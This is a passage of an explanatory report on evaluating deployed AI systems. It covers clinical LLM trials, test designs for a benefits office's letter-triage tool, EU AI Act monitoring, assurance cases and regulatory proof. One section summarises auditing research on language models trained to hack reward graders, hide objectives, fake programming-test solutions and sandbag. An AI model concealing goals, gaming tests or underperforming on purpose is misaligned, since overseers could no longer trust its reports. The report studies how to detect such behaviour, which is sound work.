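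All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole trial with current ones. Most newer studies test the model alone. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The tool recognised strokes but gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It advised a check within 24 to 48 hours for some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some of the failures come from the way testers pose such cases. Neither finding shows how well people would do with the tool.

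*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* also reports a test without users. GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to questions about breathing problems, though all three sometimes understated the urgency.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with real patients. In a Boston clinic, 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asks follow-up questions as a doctor would, which may prevent some of the gaps in Bean and colleagues' conversations. A doctor watched every chat live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

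This is encouraging, but the study had no control group, and clinic staff had already established that none of the patients needed emergency care. Reviewers who did not know who had written each plan rated the doctors' and AMIE's diagnoses about equally good, and the doctors' treatment plans more practical. However, the doctors had received AMIE's conversation and list before the appointment, so their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's.

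The best evidence on patients' health comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model checks clinicians' decisions as they work. A study by OpenAI and the clinics' operator, Penda Health, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to iAfrica. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that a later randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients also found better clinical decisions, but no significant change in short-term outcomes. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD.

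The tool may still help patients. Failures were so rare that detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients, according to epocrates. But a hospital should not take a 16% reduction in errors as evidence that patients are healthier.

### Four ways to test a system in use

The benefits office could choose among four designs, or use several in turn.

| Design | What the office does | What it can learn | Main weakness |
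|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system marks the daily post, but caseworkers do not see the marks | Recall and number of flags on current post, without risk to the writers | Nothing about how caseworkers use the marks |
| Staged release | One team uses the system first, and others follow | Practical problems, while few letters are at stake | The first team may not be typical |
| Before-and-after comparison | It compares the share of urgent letters opened within a day before and after the change | A rough estimate of the whole effect, at low cost | Other changes in the same period |
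| Randomised trial | Chance decides which teams or weeks get the marks | The effect of the system itself | Time, and the number of letters needed |

Silent running also allows a fair comparison between two versions. The four health systems kept calculating the first Epic model's scores in the background after switching to the second, so both versions scored the same patients. Ideally, both would have run silently so that neither could influence the clinicians, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. For the benefits office, silent running would mainly take staff time, because somebody has to read a sample of the post and decide which letters are urgent.

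A staged release can hide a problem that appears only at full volume. If the office starts with a tenth of the post, the system flags only five letters a day and caseworkers open them all. At full volume, it flags 50 a day and caseworkers leave ten unopened. The first stage should therefore give one team its full normal workload, including its share of flags.

A before-and-after comparison needs no control group, but it can overstate the system's effect because organisations tend to buy such a system after a bad month. Suppose caseworkers opened 50% of urgent letters within a day in February, when two of them were ill, and 76% in May with the system. Some of that gain would have come anyway when the two returned to work. Figures for several months before the change would show how much this percentage normally varies.

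Randomisation deals with such coincidences because illness and busy weeks affect both groups. But randomising individual letters would make the system look better than it is, because caseworkers who hurry to open the marked letters have less time for the unmarked ones. Randomising whole teams or weeks reduces this problem. The Kenyan trial randomised 103 clinicians instead of patients.

The number of letters a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. If caseworkers open 60% of urgent letters in time without the system and 76% with it, a trial needs about 130 urgent letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many takes little more than a month. If the figure without the system is 72%, each group needs about 1,880 urgent letters, and collecting them for both groups takes almost 19 months. Randomising by team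 takes longer still, because letters that the same people handle tend to have similar outcomes.

By the time a trial with real users ends, the provider may be selling a different model. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications on language models in healthcare. Only 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The median randomised trial tested a model that had come out 21 months earlier, and half the trials that named a model did not specify the version precisely enough to identify it.

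Slow research only partly explains the delay. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested one from a family that its developer had discontinued. The 22 trials of families still under development used models about as recent as those in other kinds of study. This group is small, but it suggests that researchers could shorten the delay by choosing newer models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also propose designing trials so that the model can be replaced.

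A sensible plan for the benefits office would be to run the system silently for a month, then introduce it team by team in random order. The office has to stage the release anyway, and the teams still waiting serve as the control group.

### Why a result expires

A good result from any of these designs applies to one system, one stream of letters and one group of staff, all of which change over time. The office might introduce an online form, after which people write two short sentences instead of a page. Caseworkers who find that four in five flags are wrong may stop hurrying to open flagged letters.

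If the system sends each letter to a language model on the provider's servers, the provider can replace that model without anybody at the office knowing. The screens look the same, and the contract may still give the same product name. The study of GPT-5.5 therefore limits its conclusions to the prompts, configurations, interfaces and period it tested.

A system can also change the data that people use to judge it. Wong and colleagues warn that sepsis alerts may lead clinicians to order more antibiotics and cultures. The study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders, so an alert could appear correct partly because of the orders it prompted. The researchers found no significant rise in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests the effect was small there.

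The benefits office would have a worse problem if it counted a letter as urgent whenever staff answered it within a day. Staff answer flagged letters first, so almost every flag would soon look correct, and an urgent letter the system missed would be counted as not urgent because it had waited. Measured recall would rise even if the system were getting worse.

### Monitoring and substantial modification under the AI Act

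Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep checking them after release. According to Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the provider must collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, and evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. Ferrario found little detail in the Act about what a plan must contain, but wrote before the Commission's template for these plans was due in February 2026.

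This duty falls on the provider, who can count flags but cannot see whether a caseworker opened a letter in time. Unless the office shares that information, the provider could truthfully report that the system still complies while 48 people a month wait too long.

Some changes after release require more than monitoring. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. According to Recital 128, the modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. Monthly retraining that the provider planned and assessed in advance is not a substantial modification. If the letter system were high-risk, using its scores to decide whose claims to reject would be one,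 because the purpose would be different.

Gradual change is harder to classify. Ferrario imagines a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and installs a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree.

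Small declines can also add up. If each of 12 monthly updates lowered the letter system's recall by half a percentage point, no single update would look important, but recall would fall from 95% to 89%. The provider should therefore compare each version with the one it originally assessed, as well as with the previous month's.

Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same as long as it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and the level at which it meets them. This would make providers write down what must stay constant. But read strictly, the last condition would mean that every small change in accuracy creates a new system, so the provider has to state in advance how much variation is acceptable. Ferrario would also combine the commitments into one overall level, so faster responses could hide a fall in recall. Setting separate limits for each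 commitment would avoid that.

Ferrario finds no explicit test in the Act for whether two installations running at the same time are the same system. If two benefits offices run model 2.3, the first with a cut-off of 30 and the second with a cut-off of 60, they have bought the same product, but the second office could not rely on the first office's test report.

### A monthly check for the letter system

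The benefits office can avoid most of this argument by testing for changes that matter to it. This requires a fixed set of a few hundred old letters, the system's log and about 15 hours of a clerk's time each month.

| Monthly check | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Run the fixed set of letters again | More marks change than in repeated runs of the tested version | Ask the provider what changed, and retest |
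| Count the flags | Fewer than 900 or more than 1,100 in 10,000 letters | Look for a change in the post or the settings, and retest |
| Read 900 random letters from those the system did not flag | Three or more are urgent | Retest |
| Time how long flagged urgent letters wait | Caseworkers open fewer than 90% within a day | Change staffing, the reading order or the cut-off |
| Ask about planned changes | New model version, scanner, form or benefit rules | Retest before relying on the marks |

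The fourth trigger would apply immediately in this example because caseworkers open only 80% in time. The remedy is to change how the office works, and retesting the model would waste a month. But if the office responds by changing the cut-off, the system is different and needs a new test.

Reading unflagged letters is the weakest of the checks. If the system misses ten urgent letters a month, as in March, a sample of 900 contains three or more of them about 7% of the time, so the check raises a false alarm roughly once every 14 months. If the number of misses doubles to 20, the check has only a 32% chance of raising an alarm in a given month and about a 69% chance within three months. At 40 misses, the monthly chance is about 78%. Also searching that month's payment records, as in the test before release, would catch some of the misses sooner.

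A retest means running the current version on recent letters, newly labelled by caseworkers, and comparing the results with the original thresholds. This takes weeks, and letters keep arriving in the meantime. The contract should therefore let the office return to the previous version at short notice, and the office should name someone who can order this without waiting for the provider to agree that anything is wrong.

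## Combining the evidence into one argument

The larger benefits office now has a one-page record of its system, the March test result, a finding about one postcode, and figures on how quickly caseworkers open flagged letters. None of these alone shows that urgent letters reach a caseworker within a day. To judge whether the combined evidence does, the office can write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

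The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case, an assurance case about safety, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system. The same structure works for less serious failures, such as a late letter.

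### Claims, evidence, assumptions and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence, such as a test report or a log, establishes facts, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. Writers usually break a large top claim into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also list their assumptions, which are statements the case relies on without proving.

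*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives equal attention to doubts, which it calls defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a pile of urgent letters that nobody has opened. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to justify the claim. For example, if the provider chose the cut-off by trying settings on the test letters, the system may still work, but the test is no longer good evidence that it does.

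Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step to be deductive where possible, so that the parent claim must be true if its sub-claims are. This often requires an extra claim that the list of sub-claims is complete, which needs its own evidence. If the writers can't make a step deductive, they should acknowledge the gap.

### A case for the letter system

The office wants the system to flag at least 95% of urgent letters, and it checks each month that caseworkers open at least 90% of the urgent letters it flags within a day. Meeting both targets gives 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the top claim could be that, with model 2.3 at a cut-off of 30, at least 85% of urgent letters reach a caseworker within a day.

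| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The office runs the version and settings that the provider tested | Test record, log, and 50 test letters run again on the installed system | Documentation, with a small test | An update could restore the standard cut-off of 60 |
| B. The system flags at least 95% of urgent letters and at most 10% of all letters | March test: 190 of 200, and 1,000 of 10,000 | Test | Recall on letters like these could be as low as 91% |
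| C. This will still be true in later months | The postcode's share of the score, and the marks that change when the office replaces the postcode | Explanation, checked by a test | Recall outside the estate was only 93% |
| D. Caseworkers open at least 90% of flagged urgent letters within a day | Times in the log | Use data | They open 80% |
| E. A clerk sorts unreadable pages on the day they arrive | Post-room record | Documentation and use data | The clerk may skip this on busy days |

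The case also assumes that "urgent" means a stopped payment or the imminent loss of a home. The tenants' association disagrees and wants to include letters about food money, and none of the evidence in the table can settle the dispute.

The top claim is false on the current figures. The doubt about D is a rebutting defeater, because only 152 of 200 urgent letters (76%) reach a caseworker in time. If caseworkers opened the highest-scoring letters first, about 173 (just over 86%) would reach them in time, and the claim would hold by a small margin.

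C would then be the weakest point. Once the evictions on the estate end, the system will flag about 186 urgent letters a month instead of 190. If caseworkers open the same share of them in time, about 170 will reach a caseworker within a day, which is 85% and leaves no margin. The office should therefore spend its next month of testing on letters from other periods. Testing more letters from months with evictions would reduce the doubt about B but not about C.

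### York's method and the place of explanations

Developers can assemble such a case while they build the system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method from the University of York. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern with the evidence it has just produced.

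| AMLAS stage | What it could mean for the letter system |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide what the model must achieve in this office, and what the clerks will do instead |
| Requirements | Turn this into measurable limits, such as 95% of urgent letters, including on faint scans |
| Data management | Specify which letters the team needs, then collect, label and check them |
| Model learning | Train the model and record the choices made |
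| Verification | Test the model against its requirements on letters kept for this purpose |
| Deployment | Install it with the office's scanner and queue, and test the whole arrangement |

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the model misses letters on faint scans during verification, for example, the team may need to add more faint scans to the training data. AMLAS requires separate data for development, internal testing and verification, so following it would have shown whether the provider had used the March letters to choose the cut-off.

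The AMLAS argument for a model starts from the claim that the model meets the safety requirements engineers set for it, in a defined environment. AMLAS explicitly assumes that those requirements are right, so the safety case for the wider system has to justify them. In the letter example, the provider can show that the model flags 95% of urgent letters, but someone else has to justify the 95% target.

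All this takes a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, and reports 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. A benefits office could reasonably manage with far fewer.

Hawkins and colleagues treat interpretability as a safety requirement only when developers can link it clearly to a safety outcome. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), by Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli, illustrates such a link with a system that helps clinicians decide when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. No complete specification exists for that decision, so good test results are necessary but don't show whether the model has learned something medically sensible.

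Jia and colleagues therefore include explanations in the argument as evidence about the model, alongside its measured performance. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety on their own. In the letter case, explanations likewise support C, where the test results stop providing evidence, but they do not support D.

### How the three kinds of evidence depend on one another

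According to the office's record, the test used all the letters from March. Once an explanation shows that one postcode raises the urgency score, the office has a reason to ask what was unusual about March, and its caseworkers remember the mass evictions. The office runs the estate's letters again with other postcodes and confirms that the postcode affects the marking. It therefore needs to run a test on letters from a month without mass evictions and add the result to the record.

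Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. The record made it possible to tell which conditions the test had left out. The explanation saved the office from having to try hundreds of possible conditions, but without the test, the office could only have suspected the postcode.

A recent experiment shows why the suspicions need testing. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor or underestimating the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It received a description of each model's inputs and training population and could query the model for predictions, but was not told which models had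 planted flaws.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. However, of the 1,089 problem reports that Liu and Yang could check, 655 (60%) failed a check on the model. Most of these described something real but too small to pass, and 164 described something the researchers could not find in the model. Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without planted flaws. A hospital that had put Astra's reports straight into an assurance case would have included many false or trivial doubts along with the serious one.

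An accurate explanation of a model can also be wrong about the world. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, such as one between two symptoms and the risk of death. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. The rest may have accurately described noise that the models had learned.

The flaws in this study were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script the researchers wrote for those three kinds found all 24 flaws, so the study doesn't show that a language model is the best auditor. It does support using explanations to identify possible problems and a program to check them before a person spends time on them.

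### Counting the same evidence twice

A second piece of evidence should raise confidence only if it could have revealed a fault that the first missed.

Suppose the office starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the system will meet its requirements on future post. An adequate system would pass the test 90% of the time and an inadequate one 10% of the time, so a pass favours the claim 9 to 1. The office then checks an explanation by changing the features it names in a fresh set of letters. An adequate system would pass this check 60% of the time and an inadequate one 20%, so a pass favours the claim 3 to 1. If the two checks are independent, the office can multiply:

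odds = 1 × 9 × 3 = 27 to 1

probability = 27 / (27 + 1) ≈ 96%

Two checks are "independent" here if passing one does not change an adequate system's chance of passing the other, and the same holds for an inadequate system.

Now suppose somebody removed the faint scans before handing over the test letters, and the office uses the same letters for both checks. A system that fails on faint scans can pass the test, and it will then pass the explanation check for the same reason. If the second check always passes when the first one does, it adds nothing:

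odds = 1 × 9 × 1 = 9 to 1

probability = 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%

The chance that the system is inadequate is therefore 10%, but an office that multiplied the odds by 3 anyway would estimate it at about 4%. Most real checks overlap only in part. If the second check favoured the claim 1.5 to 1 once the office knew the first result, the odds for the claim would be 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%.

The office cannot measure these numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting figures on such judgements. They recommend judging, in terms such as "low" or "high", how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Even impressive evidence has no weight if it would be about as likely whether the claim were true or false.

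Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose a more formal method. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, and the usual setting for true-or-false claims, uncertainty is

*u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

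For the March test, with 190 urgent letters caught and 10 missed, this gives an uncertainty of 2/202, or about 1%. If the office enters the provider's report and its own copy of the same results as separate evidence, the counts double to 380 and 20, and uncertainty falls to 0.5% even though no more letters have been tested. Herd and colleagues prevent this by adding evidence from independent sources but averaging evidence from sources that share underlying information.

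It is hard to establish that two lines of evidence are independent. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright compare an argument with two separate lines of evidence to a system that runs two versions of a program. Butler and Finelli object to such systems because engineers cannot confirm that the versions fail independently, and this objection seems to apply to arguments too. The office can at least reduce the overlap between its lines of evidence by using another month's letters, having different caseworkers label them, and finding urgent cases through payment records instead of the letters.

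### Auditors who did not know what to look for

In the letter example, the office knows what failure would look like. In a 2025 experiment, auditors had to find a fault without knowing what it was. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a language model to seek high scores from the flawed automatic graders used in its training, even at the expense of good answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, recount. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only send the model messages through an API did not find the objective, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

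The result fits the idea that the kinds of evidence work better together, since training data is a form of documentation and the weights let a team look for explanations inside the model. But it covers only four teams and one model. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so comparing them with the fourth team does not by itself show which mattered more. The researchers also gave the teams no innocent models, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models in a later game about models that hide their abilities. The auditors in that game used several kinds of method but classified only two of five models correctly.

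Researchers cannot rerun such a game with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring one country's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

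With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective added tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internal workings raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that was relatively easy to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

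More evidence could make the audit worse. Agents with summaries of earlier conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from them. In another case, an internal tool pointed to competitive programming problems, which was a good clue because the model had learned to fake solutions to programming tests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

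The combination worked when the agent used a clue to ask a specific question. One group of models argued against AI regulation when a user mentioned particular laws. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when an internal tool showed that the model was representing ideas about regulation. But it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that generate prompts, so it could also find the problem without looking inside the model.

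*AuditBench* mostly measures how much one extra tool adds to conversation with the model. It does not test the full combination that the successful teams had in 2025, because the agent has no access to the training data. The hidden behaviours were also planted. A more capable agent might use the tools better.

Goyal and colleagues examine the combination more directly. In simulated audits, they vary the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating whether it treats two groups differently. Access mattered most for detecting a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A small amount of internal access gave most of the benefit for detecting lies by language models.

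These results come from small neural networks and four language models under controlled conditions, so the exact trade-offs may not hold elsewhere. But they suggest that the best mix of evidence depends on the claim. An office that wants to know how many urgent letters a system misses should ask for more test letters. If it suspects the provider is showing results from a different system, it should ask for deeper access.

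### Whether the system needs all three

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes between alternative and complementary arguments. In an alternative argument, each piece of evidence supports the claim by itself, so some confidence remains if one piece fails. In a complementary argument, each piece covers only part of the claim. The five sub-claims about the letter system are complementary, so a perfect record for A does not make up for a failure in D. A provider who offers thorough documentation to make up for a poor test is wrongly treating the argument as an alternative one.

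The office can check whether each requirement is necessary by imagining doing without it. If the provider supplied no documentation, the office could still test the system on its own letters. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, argue that people can audit a system even if it is neither transparent nor explainable, though both qualities help. But the office would still need its own record of the version, the settings, the letters and the meaning of "urgent", or it could not tell later what the result of 190 out of 200 referred to. Some documentation is therefore necessary, but not necessarily the provider's full technical file.

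Testing is harder to replace, because understanding how a system works doesn't show how often it fails. Suppose the system followed one readable rule, "flag every letter from a person whose payment has stopped". Anyone could understand this rule completely, but somebody would still have to count the urgent letters it missed from people who were losing their homes for other reasons.

Explanation is the easiest of the three to do without in this example. The office could have found the postcode problem by breaking down its results by area, or by testing the system again after the evictions. Explanation is harder to do without when a realistic test would be unsafe, as with the pneumonia model.

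The office could also satisfy all three requirements and still not get what it wanted. Suppose the provider releases a better model that flags 196 of 200 urgent letters in a test on recent post. The documentation is complete and accurate, and the explanations pass every check. According to the log, caseworkers open 190 of the 196 within a day, so the office reports a success rate of 95% of all 200 urgent letters.

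But the post room has lost two clerks, and letters now wait three days before anyone scans them. The log starts when the scanner reads a letter, so it doesn't include the wait. None of the 190 letters reached a caseworker within a day of the date stamped on the envelope.

The list of sub-claims omits the requirement that the post room scan letters on the day they arrive, although every statement made about the model is true. Bloomfield and Rushby's demand for deductive steps could have exposed this omission, because a careful reader would have asked how a letter gets from the door to the scanner. The office can now add the missing sub-claim and compare a few date stamps with the log each month. It still cannot be certain that the list is complete, because that depends on how well the people who wrote it know the office.

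### The risk of arguing for a conclusion already reached

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. *CoDefeater* (2024) warns that trying only to prove a claim can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. Its example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some critics consider this bias endemic to assurance cases.

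Bloomfield and Rushby respond by making the search for doubts part of the method. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually arrive after the developers have spent their money. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the writers to look for defeaters at every step, and to consider writing a counter-case arguing for the opposite of the top claim. Some doubts will always remain, but the writers must have examined them and decided that they would not change the conclusion.

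A critic could easily write a counter-case arguing that the letter system leaves people in danger without help, citing the 48 urgent letters a month that reach a caseworker late and the 93% recall outside the estate. The critic could add that nobody has tested enough letters from second-language writers to know how many of theirs the system misses. The office would have to answer each point or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

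A weakness of this reply is that the writers can choose doubts that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) refers to "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and warns that people can also manipulate numerical confidence scores to look rigorous. A provider might list and answer 30 doubts about power cuts and broken scanners, but leave out any doubt about the postcode. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording why the writers included or dismissed each doubt, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. The reviewer also has to look for doubts missing from the list.

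The reply is therefore more convincing when somebody with no stake in the system's success writes some of the doubts. Before signing the contract, the office could pay the tenants' association for a few days' work on the case against the system, and give the association the test record and the reference numbers of the ten missed letters.

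## What regulators and outside assessors accept as proof

The benefits office can write its case for the letter system to its own standard. Where a regulator is involved, the law or the regulator decides what the provider has to show and who checks it. These requirements differ widely, even for similar software.

| Regime | What the provider or user must show | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | The system meets the Act's requirements | The provider; authorities can inspect later |
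| EU AI Act, biometrics | The same | An outside assessor, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards |
| US medical devices | The device is safe and effective for its intended use, or equivalent to one already on sale | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before sale |
| US bank models | The design is sound and the predictions match what happens | Bank staff who did not build the model, then bank examiners |
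| European aviation | The training process was sound and the people involved can understand the outputs | The aviation authority, before use |
| AI Verify, Singapore | The company followed good practice and ran some tests | The company, or a tester it hires |
| US consumer protection | The company has evidence for its advertising | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), usually after sale |

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

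The letter system may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, but a system that helps the office decide whose payments to stop would fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two versions of this assessment.

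Under the procedure called internal control, the provider assesses its own compliance. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process and post-release monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to see the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

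In the other version, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation. It has access to the training and test data and can ask for more evidence. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it has to run adequate tests itself. A provider that thought a result like the smaller office's 96% was good would probably approve it again in a self-assessment, but an assessor with the test letters could count the 30 missed ones.

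Yet providers use internal control in seven of the eight areas on the Annex III list, which include hiring, education, policing and public benefits. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where a provider can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards (European technical standards written to match the law) or substitute specifications from the Commission. If these don't exist or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. Delays in writing the standards therefore push biometrics providers towards outside assessment, but don't change who checks the payment system.

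Manufacturers of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, follow the procedure in those laws, with the AI requirements added. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Where product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

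The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation from Parliament. Under Article 43, it has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The effectiveness of self-assessment will be hard to judge until providers have assessed some systems and authorities have inspected them.

### What following a standard proves

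Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider's system complying with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act, so a buyer can look up which requirements the presumption covers.

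The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, transparency, logging and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, this standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published its reference. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed as still under development the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, datasets and conformity assessment. The quality management standard still appears to be the only one in force.

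EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. The Act requires a quality management system to include procedures for testing and validation, so a provider that follows the standard should have and follow these procedures. The company behind the 96% system could have done this and still tested against the wrong metric. Following the standard would give the company a presumption that its quality management complies with the Act, but not that its system is accurate.

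Buyers may also see certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate may suggest that a company is careful, but it does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission did not adopt the standard for that purpose because its goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

To speed up the late standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final formal vote on some drafts if the earlier consultation goes well. They will then address comments from the consultation in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). So if an expert points out that a draft lets providers hide missed cases in an average, the standards bodies could publish the standard before fixing the flaw. The Commission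 could still refuse to list the standard, since it reviews each one against the Act.

These committees are deciding in detail what will count as proof, and outsiders have trouble following how they decide. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A more transparent process may matter as much to the tenants' association as access to one provider's file, because a standard could affect every system of the kind it covers.

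### The timetable after the July 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them because the standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that enforce the Act.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due |
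| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules apply to Annex III uses |
| 28 January 2028 | Assessors already approved under product laws must have applied for approval under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The last row affects the benefits office most. European Parliament Research expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, but systems already on the market get longer. If the office installs the payment system in October 2027, the office and the provider have until August 2030 to comply, unless somebody significantly changes the design before then. For almost three years, the office could be stopping payments with a system that neither the provider nor anyone else has assessed under the Act.

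The exemption has no end date for systems sold to private buyers. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies in 2029 without a conformity assessment. The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design. This gives the company a reason to avoid significant changes to an old model, even one with known faults, although the cost of supporting old software will probably limit how long it does so. A buyer can avoid the problem by writing into the contract the documentation and tests the Act would require of a new system.

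### Medical devices, bank models and aircraft

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must define its intended use, and the FDA judges the evidence in relation to that use. For the riskiest devices, the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Under federal regulations, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. The maker must support both claims with valid scientific evidence, which excludes isolated case reports and unsupported opinions.

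Of the regimes compared here, this one comes closest to testing whether a system achieves its purpose. Its definitions mention results in patients but not explanations, so a maker could in principle satisfy them with a model nobody understands.

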